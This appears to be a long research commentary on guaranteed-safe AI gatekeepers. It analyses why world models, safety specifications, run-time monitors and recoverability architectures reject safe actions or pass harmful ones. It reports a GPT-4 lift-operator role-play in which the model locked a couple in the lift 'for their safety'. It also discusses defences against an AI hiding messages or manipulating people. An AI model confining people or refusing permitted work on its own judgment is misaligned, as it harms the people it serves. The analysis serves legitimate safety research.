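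In the three-theory example, the operator might put the probability of a faulty update between 0 and 5% and divide the rest between the other two theories in the same proportions as before. The average harm is then between about 0.1% and 1.6%. The gate uses the upper figure and rejects the schedule, though it would pass the schedule if the operator could show that the probability of a faulty update is below 2.9%. This gate is more cautious than one that averages with a fixed 2% for the update, but less cautious than one that uses the worst theory's 30% without weighting it by probability.

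Even narrow probability ranges can cause rejections, because the model may not specify how the uncertain events are related. Suppose that a line overloads only if two groups of batteries both fail to respond, and that each group fails with a probability of at most 0.5%. If the failures are independent, the chance of an overload is at most 1 in 40,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the model allows any relationship between the failures, they could always occur together, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 200. The gate then has to reject a schedule that may be safe. Better data on each group alone would help only if it showed that one group's failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, the operator would need evidence about how often the two groups fail together. Such ranges also tend to widen as the model looks further ahead.

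### Can any action satisfy a million models?

If a single plausible theory is enough to block an action, a gatekeeper for the open world might approve nothing. In a comment on Dalrymple's plans, Fabien Roger illustrated this worry with a screen that is meant to show which Python program is running on his computer. The world model would have to recognise any action that uses a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, to tamper with the screen. Roger asked whether the model would have to include every zero-day, or whether engineers would have to verify all the computer's hardware and software. He also suggested a conservative alternative, a simple model that outputs "maybe a zero-day" whenever an action goes beyond what it explicitly covers.

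In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic argued that if the world model can't tell zero-days from safe code, the gatekeeper would never let any code run. Caution doesn't solve this, because the gatekeeper lacks the ability to predict, and a model with that ability might have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it checks.

The gate probably wouldn't reject every program, because it only has to show that the proposed action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. A program that adds up two columns of figures with a small set of well-understood instructions might pass. But the gate would still reject complicated or unusual code at a high rate, and that is much of what people want from an AI programmer.

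The same critic questioned whether Bayesian methods would help. If combining five neural networks isn't enough to capture the uncertainty, a gatekeeper may need a very large sample of models. The critic asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?"

Joar Skalse, the paper's second author, replied that we can be almost certain of a partial hypothesis even if every complete model has a tiny probability. If we pick a random building on Earth, each possible floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, yet we can be nearly sure that the building has a door and a roof. Skalse said such partial hypotheses are enough in many cases, and possibly in all.

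This reply works well for a gate that averages over models, since a few strange floor plans hardly affect the average. It works less well for a worst-theory gate, which treats the building as having no door if even one of the floor plans it has kept lacks one. Near-certainty that there is a door is enough for such a gate only if the floor plans without one are improbable enough for the gate to discard.

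Skalse's other reply is more helpful to a worst-theory gate. He argued that a world model only has to predict the variables that matter for the safety specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's proposal that uses his online name, gives a similar example. If a robot is conducting a chemistry experiment, the model has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but otherwise it can generally leave out the microscopic level.

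The exploding bandit shows how much this could help. The risk from an arm with three features depends on only three of the ten hidden digits, so the 1,024 theories fall into eight groups of 128 that each assign the arm a single risk. Each group has a prior of 1/8, so α can be as high as about 0.006 instead of 0.00005. A false group drops out once the data favour the true one by about 160 to 1, compared with 20,000 to 1 for a single theory. The guarantee becomes somewhat weaker, because it holds on average over the seven irrelevant digits and may fail more often for particular combinations of them.

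The critic doubted that real problems can be divided this way. Safety-relevant variables can depend on arbitrary intermediate ones, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else. For example, the specification for Roger's screen covers one display, but almost any code on the computer could affect that display. The critic also pointed out that conventional tools can already verify things like bridges, and asked for interesting cases that a world model could handle and those tools can't.

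Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body that could prove whether a chemical is harmful to ingest. Such a model could check the proposals of an AI system that develops drugs, even if the model left out much of the system's knowledge. He acknowledged that nobody can build one with current tools, but thought AI might make it possible fairly soon. He also conceded that some ambitious specifications would need a very capable world model.

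Skalse's argument is stronger where engineers can isolate the relevant variables, by physical design or by restricting what the AI system can do. A gatekeeper may then have to deal with only a few groups of theories, and uncertainty need not cause many refusals. The critic's argument seems stronger for a general-purpose system that acts through people and ordinary computers, because so many theories about them bear on whether an action is harmful. Neither offered a measured rejection rate.

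### Models that cover only part of the world

Partial models are also desirable because the guarantee of Bengio and colleagues assumes that the true theory is in the set, and no set of complete theories is likely to contain an exact description of the real world. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the result, lists robustness to this kind of error as a hard problem that remains. A designer can add more theories to try to include the true one, but if all the theories are equally likely, each addition lowers the prior of every theory. The designer then has to lower α, which leads to more refusals.

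Burgess and Cohen, in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, develop a version in which a model doesn't have to predict every observation. A weather model, for instance, is active only when the next observation is about the weather. They report a proof that if the set contains one accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate whenever that model is active, so the set no longer has to contain a model that is correct about everything. They also report a bound on harm that holds with probability 1 − δ while that model is active.

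The next planned step is to prove that the bound converges to the true value, so that it eventually stops overestimating the danger. That would directly address overcaution, at least for actions that an accurate partial model covers. If an action falls outside every such model, the bound gives no information about its risk, and a strict gatekeeper would have to refuse it.

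## What happens when the safety specification is incomplete?

Even with an accurate world model, a gatekeeper may have no basis for judging an action if the specification has no rule about one of the action's effects. The designer can decide in advance how the gatekeeper treats such actions, or try to fill the gaps with more rules or broader ones. Each approach produces false rejections, false acceptances or both.

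### Refusing or allowing what the rules don't cover

The alternative to default deny is default permit, which refuses only what the specification explicitly forbids. Suppose 30% of the acceptable actions an AI system proposes have some effect the specification doesn't cover. Default deny refuses all of them, so its false rejection rate is at least 30%, however good the model and the verifier are. Default permit refuses none of them for that reason, but it also allows every harmful action that the specification doesn't explicitly forbid.

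Which default is better depends on how many of the uncovered actions are harmful. If a harmful action does 100 times as much harm as a useful one does good, default permit is better on average if fewer than about 1 in 100 uncovered actions are harmful. If the ratio is 10,000 to 1, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. The share of harmful actions is hard to estimate because the designers never thought of many of the uncovered actions.

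DNA synthesis illustrates the choice between refusing and permitting whatever a specification doesn't cover. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, writes that today's synthesis machines let anybody make anything. He wants a gatekeeper between the AI system and the machine that refuses every sequence missing from a list of safe ones, which a biosafety board might draw up. This gatekeeper doesn't have to predict what a sequence would do in the body, but it refuses any newly designed sequence until the board approves it. A laboratory that reorders standard sequences would have few orders refused, while an AI system that designs new proteins would at first have all of them refused. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This default-permit approach would allow new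 medicines, but also new pathogens.

Default deny protects only against effects that the world model represents. If a grid model has no variable for battery wear, the verifier can't detect that a schedule will wear out people's home batteries, and the schedule passes whether the default is to allow or deny. If the model tracked every effect, default deny would refuse practically everything, because almost any action has some effect that no rule allows. A more detailed world model can therefore cause more refusals unless the designers extend the specification too.

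### How clauses add up

Designers can fill the gaps by adding clauses, but an action then has to satisfy all of them. Suppose a specification has 100 clauses, each of which wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable actions, and these errors are independent. An acceptable action passes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the gatekeeper rejects about 63% of acceptable actions. To keep the overall rate of wrongful rejection at 5%, each clause could wrongly reject only about 0.05% of acceptable actions.

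Real clauses are not independent, because those that use the same vague term or depend on the same faulty part of the world model tend to refuse the same actions. If each of 100 clauses wrongly refuses 1% of acceptable actions, the total can range from 1%, when they all refuse the same actions, to 100%, when no two refuse the same action. Most clauses also apply to only one kind of work. If ten clauses apply to any given action, and each wrongly refuses 1% of the acceptable actions it applies to, the gatekeeper would wrongly refuse about 10% of acceptable actions, assuming independent errors. The rate may be higher for a general-purpose AI system, because a single action, such as ordering chemicals under a contract, can fall under the rules for several kinds of work.

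Clauses can also conflict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an exercise in which the AI company Anthropic asked the public to propose rules for its models. The proposals included that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. If two clauses contradict each other, a gatekeeper that enforces both will refuse every action to which both apply. Under one legal canon, neither of two truly contradictory provisions takes effect, which in a specification would leave a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked "rulebook" for self-driving cars, which would presumably let a car cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist.

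Designers can test whether a specification is too strict. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a way to test a computer program's specification before anyone has written the program. The tester checks that the specification accepts examples of correct inputs and outputs, then changes the outputs and checks that it rejects the changed versions.

Something similar could work for a safety specification, given a representative sample of actions that people agree are acceptable. To be 95% confident that a single clause wrongly refuses less than 0.05% of acceptable actions, a designer would need to test it on about 6,000 such actions and see no refusals. For the whole specification, 59 actions without a refusal are enough to be 95% confident that it wrongly refuses less than 5%. However, it is hard to get a representative sample of the actions a general-purpose AI system will propose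 in future.

Expert reviewers can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a two-line specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### The virus test

A designer can also replace a harm that is hard to define with a condition that is easier to check. Ammann's virus test, from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, would have the gatekeeper refuse every sequence that could help a particle enter human cells. If its model of how proteins interact with cells is sound, the gatekeeper would stop every virus that could infect a person. The useful gene therapies it would also refuse may be a small share of all orders but a much larger share of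 the orders' total value.

Ammann acknowledges that a protein's tendency to bind to human cells is too broad a measure, since many useful drugs also do this. She proposes a second stage, in which researchers build up a stock of antibodies that neutralise the potentially dangerous proteins. The gate would refuse only the sequences for which nobody can find an antibody. This would allow many more therapies, but the guarantee would be weaker because safety would depend on detecting an outbreak and producing the right antibody in time. Ammann says the scheme is beyond current capabilities.

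The virus test also misses some harms, so it is both too broad and too narrow as a definition of harmful DNA. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Such a sequence might pass the test because it doesn't help anything enter cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match our judgments of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once an AI system optimises for it. The virus test avoids this problem within its own domain, because a virus can't infect anyone without entering a cell, so an AI system won't find an exception however hard it searches. A test for similarity to known viruses might allow more gene therapies, but a capable AI system could design a dangerous virus that resembles none of them.

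### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Some false rejections occur because the situation is already dangerous. Suppose a disease kills 5% of untreated patients and 2% of treated ones, and the specification limits the probability of death to 1%. A gatekeeper applying this absolute limit would reject the treatment, although it would prevent three deaths per 100 patients. A limit set relative to doing nothing would allow the treatment because it lowers the risk. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA mentions this kind of relative limit as one possible specification.

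The rule has to specify exactly what it compares. It could compare death rates, as in this example, or limit the probability that the treatment kills someone who would otherwise have lived. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm* that a clinical trial can only put bounds on this probability, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. In the example, the treatment might save 3% of patients and kill nobody who would have lived, or it might save all of the 5% who would have died and kill a different 2%. The probability is therefore between 0 and 2%. If the limit is 1%, a gate that uses the upper bound refuses the treatment after all, and a larger trial of the same kind would not change that.

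Sawant and Stensrud also show that such comparisons can go round in a circle. Their invented example has three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

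A gate that always compares a proposal with current practice can approve two changes in a row that lead to a treatment it would have rejected at the start. Suppose it approves a change of treatment if the change helps at least as many patients as it harms. From worst to best, the possible outcomes are death, resistance to strong antibiotics, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. The gate approves a change from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then one from strong to weak antibiotics, because at least half the patients benefit each time. But it rejects a direct change from no treatment to weak antibiotics, because at least two-thirds of patients would be worse off.

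Sawant and Stensrud prefer to score each outcome and compare the averages, which can't produce a circle. If the six outcomes score from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. However, someone then has to decide how much worse death is than drug-resistant tuberculosis, and the gate's decisions will depend on the answer.

Doing nothing is often the wrong default action to measure harm against. If an existing treatment already reduces mortality to 1.5%, a new one with 2% mortality looks good compared with no treatment but bad compared with the existing one. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the user's question about harm, but they offer no general method for choosing it.

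Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In a car at motorway speed, it means nobody steers. Almost any manoeuvre is safer than that, so a relative rule with this baseline would pass reckless driving. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes more generally that inaction baselines are not always safe. A gatekeeper will wrongly accept actions if the baseline is too dangerous and wrongly reject them if it is too demanding.

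The designer also has to decide when "doing nothing" begins. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines for penalising an AI agent's side effects, and a gatekeeper could use any of them:

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began work. A gate with this baseline may refuse an action because of changes that would have happened anyway, such as the evening rise in electricity demand.
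- **The inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **The stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from its latest step onward.

The difference between the two inaction baselines matters when small risks add up. Suppose each of 100 actions adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a blackout, and the limit is 0.2 points above the baseline. The gate passes all 100 actions with the stepwise baseline, so the risk rises by 10 points, but it rejects the third action with the inaction baseline.

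A different drawback of the inaction baseline is that an agent can move closer to it by undoing its own useful work. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that undoing one's own effects is sometimes desirable, for example to prevent delayed damage. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo effects, whether or not undoing them is desirable.

### Rules with more than one meaning

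A specification may cover an action without settling whether it is acceptable. He and colleagues note that an AI model could interpret the rule "minimize harm" as covering only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too. They also describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After GPT-4 was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go down to the lobby. It locked them in the lift for their safety, then later released them because longer confinement might do more harm than good. A gatekeeper with a broad definition of harm might have rejected both taking them to the lobby and keeping them in the lift.

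He and colleagues tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They revised ambiguous rules, and they gave a panel of interpreters instructions on how to read the rules. Both remedies made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent. Greater consistency wouldn't necessarily reduce false rejections, because interpreters can all agree on a reading that is too strict.

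Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a gatekeeper could use several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. Suppose a rule limits the probability of harm to a customer to 1%, and an AI system wants to send a letter demanding payment of an overdue bill. The probability of harm is 0.01% if harm means physical injury, and 20% if it also includes distress. A gate that averages over the two definitions blocks the letter if the broader definition has a probability above about 5%. A gate that uses the definition giving the highest probability of harm, like the worst-theory gate for world models, blocks the letter unless it has discarded the broader definition.

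Observations can rule out a false theory about the grid, but data about customers can't show what a rule means by "harm", so somebody has to ask whoever wrote the rule. Lahiri likewise argues that only the user of a piece of software can say whether its specification is correct. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one of the 2s or removing both.

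A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. A similar question about the payment letter could prevent many false rejections of similar letters. Lahiri acknowledges that results so far come mostly from self-contained benchmark problems, and that real software has side effects and complex dependencies.

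Methods from programming may also be too permissive for a safety gate. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes a good formal specification as one that accepts every program the user would consider correct, and possibly others. A safety specification should instead exclude every unsafe action, even if it also excludes some safe ones. Specifications written by language models can be far too loose for this purpose. Lahiri reports that output checks written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from Java projects.

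Safety rules also differ from a request for a program because they usually affect many people, who may disagree about what counts as harm. If 60% of them have the narrow reading in mind and 40% the broad one, the distribution represents a disagreement that asking more people won't resolve. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists how to combine such preferences fairly as an open problem.

### Can anyone specify safety in an open setting?

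Some critics think these problems rule out strong guarantees for the AI risks that matter most. Dickson argues that a proof about harmful DNA requires a full specification of harm, and that misinformation may be even harder to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. The designer of a chatbot's specification also can't know whether a user will put an answer in a political speech, post it online or email it to a stranger.

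Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* goes further and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical.

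Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification only has to define the states a system must not enter in a particular context, which is much easier than describing everything people value. For a power grid, engineers can define an overloaded line without knowing what anyone wants the electricity for, and they can specify separately how well the system should perform. Dalrymple and colleagues add that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even where they can't define correct behaviour for its object-recognition component. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the actual proposals involve checking narrower questions than whether any possible DNA sequence is harmful.

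This reply is convincing where the dangerous states are few and easy to describe physically. But a list of forbidden states permits everything not on it, and the critics' point is that nobody can list every danger in an open setting. A designer could instead list the safe states and refuse everything else. That would remove the critics' objection to the gate's safety, but their point would still be a reason to expect a high rejection rate.

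The same problem arises with AI systems that might manipulate people. One commenter asked Ammann how a specification could stop an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Her post gives a partial answer, intended as a defence against hidden messages. The AI system would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. It could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it could convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This rule is very restrictive, because an essay or a piece of advice has no single correct version. Ammann suggests relaxing it to a limit on how much information the AI system's choice of solution can carry. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would satisfy the strict version, and nobody in the discussion offered an estimate.

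## What happens when an action's consequences have no clear end?

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the safety specification. This may be manageable for a grid schedule that expires at 18:00. But many useful actions have effects with no such cut-off, and a gatekeeper can't approve them without proving something about all of those effects.

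Consequences can be open-ended in three ways. They can continue for a long time, as when a dam changes a river for a century. They can spread to parts of the world that the model leaves out, as when a factory's new solvent ends up in the groundwater. They can also depend on how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's good safety record may stop being a guide to its future safety once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

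One proposal is to model people by listing the ways they might behave, without giving each a probability. The verifier has to check the action against every listed behavior. This keeps the guarantee sound, but it can be very restrictive. Suppose 10,000 households each have an independent 10% chance of unplugging their battery. More than 99.9% of the time, between 900 and 1,100 will unplug. But if the model only lists unplugging as something each household may do, the verifier has to allow for all 10,000 doing so at once, and the gate refuses any schedule that needs the batteries. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their actions.

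### How a harm budget shrinks

Dalrymple's original thesis limits the probability that a whole trajectory, the full course of events after deployment, is unsafe. All the steps share that limit. If it is 1% and the steps are equally risky, each of 25 steps can have a risk of about 0.04%, while each of 2,500 steps can have a risk of only about 0.0004%.

The gate can therefore reject a long run even when every step is very safe. Suppose that, because of uncertainty in the model, the verifier can't prove that a step's risk is below 0.001%. For a run of 25 steps, it can prove that the total risk is at most 0.025%, and the run passes easily. Beyond 1,000 steps, the bound exceeds 1% and the gate blocks any further steps, even if the true risk is a thousandth of that bound.

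The gate could subtract each action's proven risk from the remaining risk budget instead of dividing the budget equally, so that low-risk routine steps leave room for a few riskier ones. But the budget still runs out, and the gate then refuses whatever comes next, however valuable. If the run has no end date, the designer could give the first year half the budget, the second year a quarter, and so on, but the tenth year would get only about a thousandth of the budget.

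Engineers often avoid this problem by limiting the rate of harm instead of the total. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a truck on a motorway with an acceptable risk of death of 1 in 100 million hours. A limit on the rate is never used up, but it lets harm accumulate. A million trucks driving 2,000 hours a year each would be allowed about 20 deaths a year. A society might accept that for road accidents, but a rate is a poor limit for a catastrophe that can happen only once, since a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century.

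Errors in the world model add up too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 0.1%, that is 97.5% for 25 steps and only 8% for 2,500. The real probabilities could be much higher than these lower bounds, because many model errors are harmless. But a gatekeeper that treated every possible model error as possible harm would reject even the 25-step run if its limit on the probability of harm were 1%.

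### Why predictions widen

Suppose a room is at 20°C, the heater runs at a fixed output, and under the model the temperature can drift by up to 0.5°C an hour in either direction. After *n* hours, the predicted range is 20 ± 0.5*n* degrees. If the specification forbids 26°C or more, the range includes a forbidden temperature after 12 hours, so the gate can't approve a plan that long.

The danger may be tiny. If each hour's drift is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the typical deviation after 12 hours is about 1°C, and the room reaches 26°C only if it drifts by the maximum in the same direction every hour. The model allows this because it doesn't rule out a steady cause, such as a broken vent.

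How fast a range widens depends on the system. If a thermostat removes a fifth of any deviation each hour and the temperature then drifts by up to 0.5°C, it never strays more than 2.5°C from its target, and the verifier can approve the plan with no time limit. Without any correction, the range grows steadily, and halving the hourly drift doubles the length of time the verifier can approve. In a chaotic system, existing errors grow. An error of 0.1°C that grows by half every hour reaches 6°C after about ten hours, and halving the initial error delays this by less than two hours.

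This is why Ammann restricts the approach to domains where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. A commenter on her post finds it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be narrow enough to rule out anything that matters. The arithmetic supports that objection for long predictions of chaotic systems, but not for systems that correct their own errors.

Fixed plans make predictions wider than they need to be. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) simulated robots that cross a circle and must stay more than 1.7 units apart. When they made each robot's position and velocity uncertain by 0.1, the predicted regions grew at every step, because the planned commands didn't correct for the errors. With their time step of 0.3, the velocity error adds 0.03 to the position error at each step. After ten steps each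 robot could be 0.4 from its predicted position, so the predicted gap between two robots would have to be about 2.5 for the gate to guarantee 1.7.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, objects that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". His reason, which Ammann quotes in her post, is that a proof would require perfectly quantifying what the model doesn't know, and that this is impossible. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes an open world as one that contains unknown failure modes and novel categories and behaviours.

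Engineers can estimate uncertainty from data in familiar situations, but in an unfamiliar one the system first has to recognise that it is unfamiliar. Dietterich says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. He gives the example of a neural network trained on six classes of small images and then shown images from four new classes. The network had learned internal features that separate the known classes. In the space defined by those features, most of the new images fell near the centre, away from the known images, but others fell among the known images. A detector that relies on those features would classify the second group as familiar. Training on much more varied data should give better features, but it still wouldn't guarantee that the system detects all novelty.

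A danger may also not appear in the data because people react to avoid it. In another of Dietterich's examples, a pedestrian sees a self-driving car coming and jumps out of the way. The car records that it kept the required two metres and logs no problem. A world model fitted to such records would predict that the manoeuvre is safe, though its safety depends on pedestrians jumping out of the way.

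A gatekeeper will reject every action if its predictions always include a substantial chance that something unknown will cause harm. But if the predictions include only the unknowns that somebody has thought of or a detector has found, the gatekeeper's guarantee doesn't cover the rest.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model by arguing that, in many of the worst scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it should be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument is reasonable for deliberate harm by a very capable system but less convincing for accidents, which can happen without anyone predicting anything. Even against a deliberate plan, which needs only one predictable route to harm, a proof of safety has to rule out every route.

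### Certifying a limited period

Another option is to certify an AI system only for a finite period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If the verifier hasn't approved it again by the end of that period, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. With the uncorrected heater, making a new plan every six hours from a fresh temperature reading would keep each prediction within 3°C of that reading. The gate could keep approving plans as long as the room stayed well below 26°C.

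Ammann adds that even guarantees over fairly short periods could help a lot. A shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to find the next one, so the best length depends on the application.

Short periods don't stop risks from adding up. More importantly, the period limits how long the AI system acts, but not how long the effects last. An AI system can send an email under a certificate that covers one second, and the recipient may act on the email a year later.

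The certificate also has to cover the state in which the period ends. A car could be safe for the next ten seconds and hit a wall in the eleventh, so the gate has to show that, at the end of the ten seconds, the car can still reach a safe state. Ammann's answer to Dietterich relies on this weaker requirement that the system stay recoverable.

### How black-box simplex keeps a system recoverable

In a simplex architecture, an advanced controller does the useful work and a simpler baseline controller can take over if necessary. Engineers normally have to verify the baseline controller in advance. The black-box version that Mehmood and colleagues propose removes this requirement, so that both controllers can be unreliable neural networks. A trusted decision module repeats four steps with them:

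1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller builds a backup plan that begins with this command and then brings the system to safety. For a car, the plan might be to pull over and stop.
3. The decision module checks that the whole plan keeps the system in acceptable states forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. If so, it stores the plan in place of the old one. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
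4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the cycle starts again.

The recoverable set contains every state from which some plan is permanently safe. If the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the system out of this set, no backup plan can pass the check, so the system switches to the plan it stored earlier. It switches back to the advanced controller as soon as a new plan passes.

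Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the lorry, it can safely continue for one more second. At 40 metres it has to brake, whatever the advanced controller proposes. If the model only guarantees braking of 4 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 50 metres. The car then has to brake at the 60-metre point, because another second of driving would leave it only 40 metres. The uncertainty makes it brake one second earlier. In both cases, the decision module needs no information about the rest of the journey.

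Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. In one of their simulations, the method kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

Under their second theorem, the advanced controller keeps control at every step if all its commands are recoverable, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. In practice, a false rejection can occur whenever the baseline controller misses a safe plan or the decision module rejects one. Fixing the plan in advance causes further rejections. For example, if a gust from the left calls for steering left and one from the right for steering right, a driver who waits for the gust can cope with either, but there may be no fixed sequence of commands that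 copes with both.

Ammann says that this architecture only requires verifying the advanced controller over a short horizon. The backup plan must still be proved safe forever, but it ends in a state where that is much easier to prove. For example, a parked car can stay parked, and two robots moving apart in straight lines will never meet. Some backup plans are permanently safe only in the model. The aircraft's first backup plan is to fly in circles forever, but a real aircraft would run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling more modestly, as a way to allow time for human intervention.

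### Four actions

Adjusting a thermostat is an easy case. If an AI system raises the setting from 19°C to 21°C, the fallback is to lower it again, and the effect fades within hours. The physics is simple, the people in the room can override the system, and the usual settings are far from the limits. A gate should be able to approve nearly all such adjustments, though it would have to be stricter in a vaccine store, where even a brief error could permanently damage the vaccines.

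Version control keeps every earlier version of a file, so anyone can restore the old file after an edit, provided the AI system can't delete the history. But restoring the file doesn't undo the edit's other effects. If a payroll program reads the edited file before anybody reverses the change, the wrong payments still go out, and if the edit exposes a password, someone may have copied it. The gate could approve almost any edit to an isolated copy that no other program reads. Putting the edited version into use would then be a separate action with its own check, and probably a much higher rejection rate.

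An action is recoverable if the system can stay in acceptable states afterwards, even if the action can't be reversed. Nobody can reliably unsend an email confirming a meeting, but the email could still pass if the gate could show that no response to it leads to a forbidden state. This is impossible if the model allows the recipient any response, because the recipient might drive to the meeting and have a fatal accident. It doesn't help to count only harm that would not have occurred if the AI system had done nothing, since the recipient might not have travelled without the email.

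The designer could assign probabilities to people's responses, which requires good data about them. One commenter on Ammann's post interprets her information limit as an assumption that people are safe from manipulation by messages shorter than some number of bits. The commenter would set different limits for different periods, because 1,000 hostile bits are more dangerous in a minute than over a year. But the commenter concedes that nobody knows what the limits should be. At one bit per letter, a common rough estimate for English, a 100-word email contains about 500 bits.

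A simpler option is to restrict the specification to the email itself, for example by requiring an approved recipient and no confidential figures. Such a gate could pass most routine emails, but its proof would cover only the message, not the consequences of sending it. Holding each email for ten minutes would leave time to cancel it, but this helps only if a person or program finds a reason to do so.

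Publishing a discovery is the hardest of the four. Suppose an AI system finds a cheaper way to make an industrial enzyme and proposes to put the method online. The effects have no end date, spread wherever the method is useful, and depend on what strangers do with it. Once people have copied the method, it can't be recalled. A short certificate doesn't help either, because publication takes only a moment. A strict gate would require proof that nobody is likely to use the method for serious harm at any time in the future, even with tools that may not exist yet.

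Such a gate would probably refuse nearly all publications, harmful or not, so its false rejection rate for this kind of action could be close to 100%. The value-weighted loss could also be large, since some discoveries are very valuable. Ammann lists research and development among the good uses for the approach. This is compatible with a high rejection rate for publications if the gate supervises how a laboratory runs its experiments and people decide what to publish.

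Recovery can also fail because there is no safe fallback, as when a surgical robot is halfway through an operation that a simple backup controller can't finish. If the patient is already in danger, there may be no permanently safe plan even at the start. In that case the safety theorem doesn't apply, and a gate that required such a plan would reject every option.

### Which part of the objection survives

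Recoverability partly answers Dietterich's objection. If a gatekeeper only has to establish what could happen in the next step and whether the fallback will work, it doesn't have to quantify everything unknown about the future. For the car and the lorry, that leaves far fewer unknowns.

But the list still has to be complete, and in an open world nobody can prove that it is. Black ice that the model doesn't include would make the car's position harder to predict and its brakes less effective at the same time, so the proof that the car can recover would fail when the car needed to recover.

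As a further defence, Ammann proposes a run-time monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy if they disagree. The critic who called her claims risible supports monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if one believed in the guarantee. This seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. Still, a monitor will miss some novelties, for the reasons Dietterich gives, and its false alarms will interrupt useful work.

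Dietterich concludes that safety requires continual control and redesign. He counts budget cuts, staff reductions and novelty in the environment among the disturbances that push a system towards the edge of safety. A proof made at deployment would need regular renewal even if nobody had changed the AI system.

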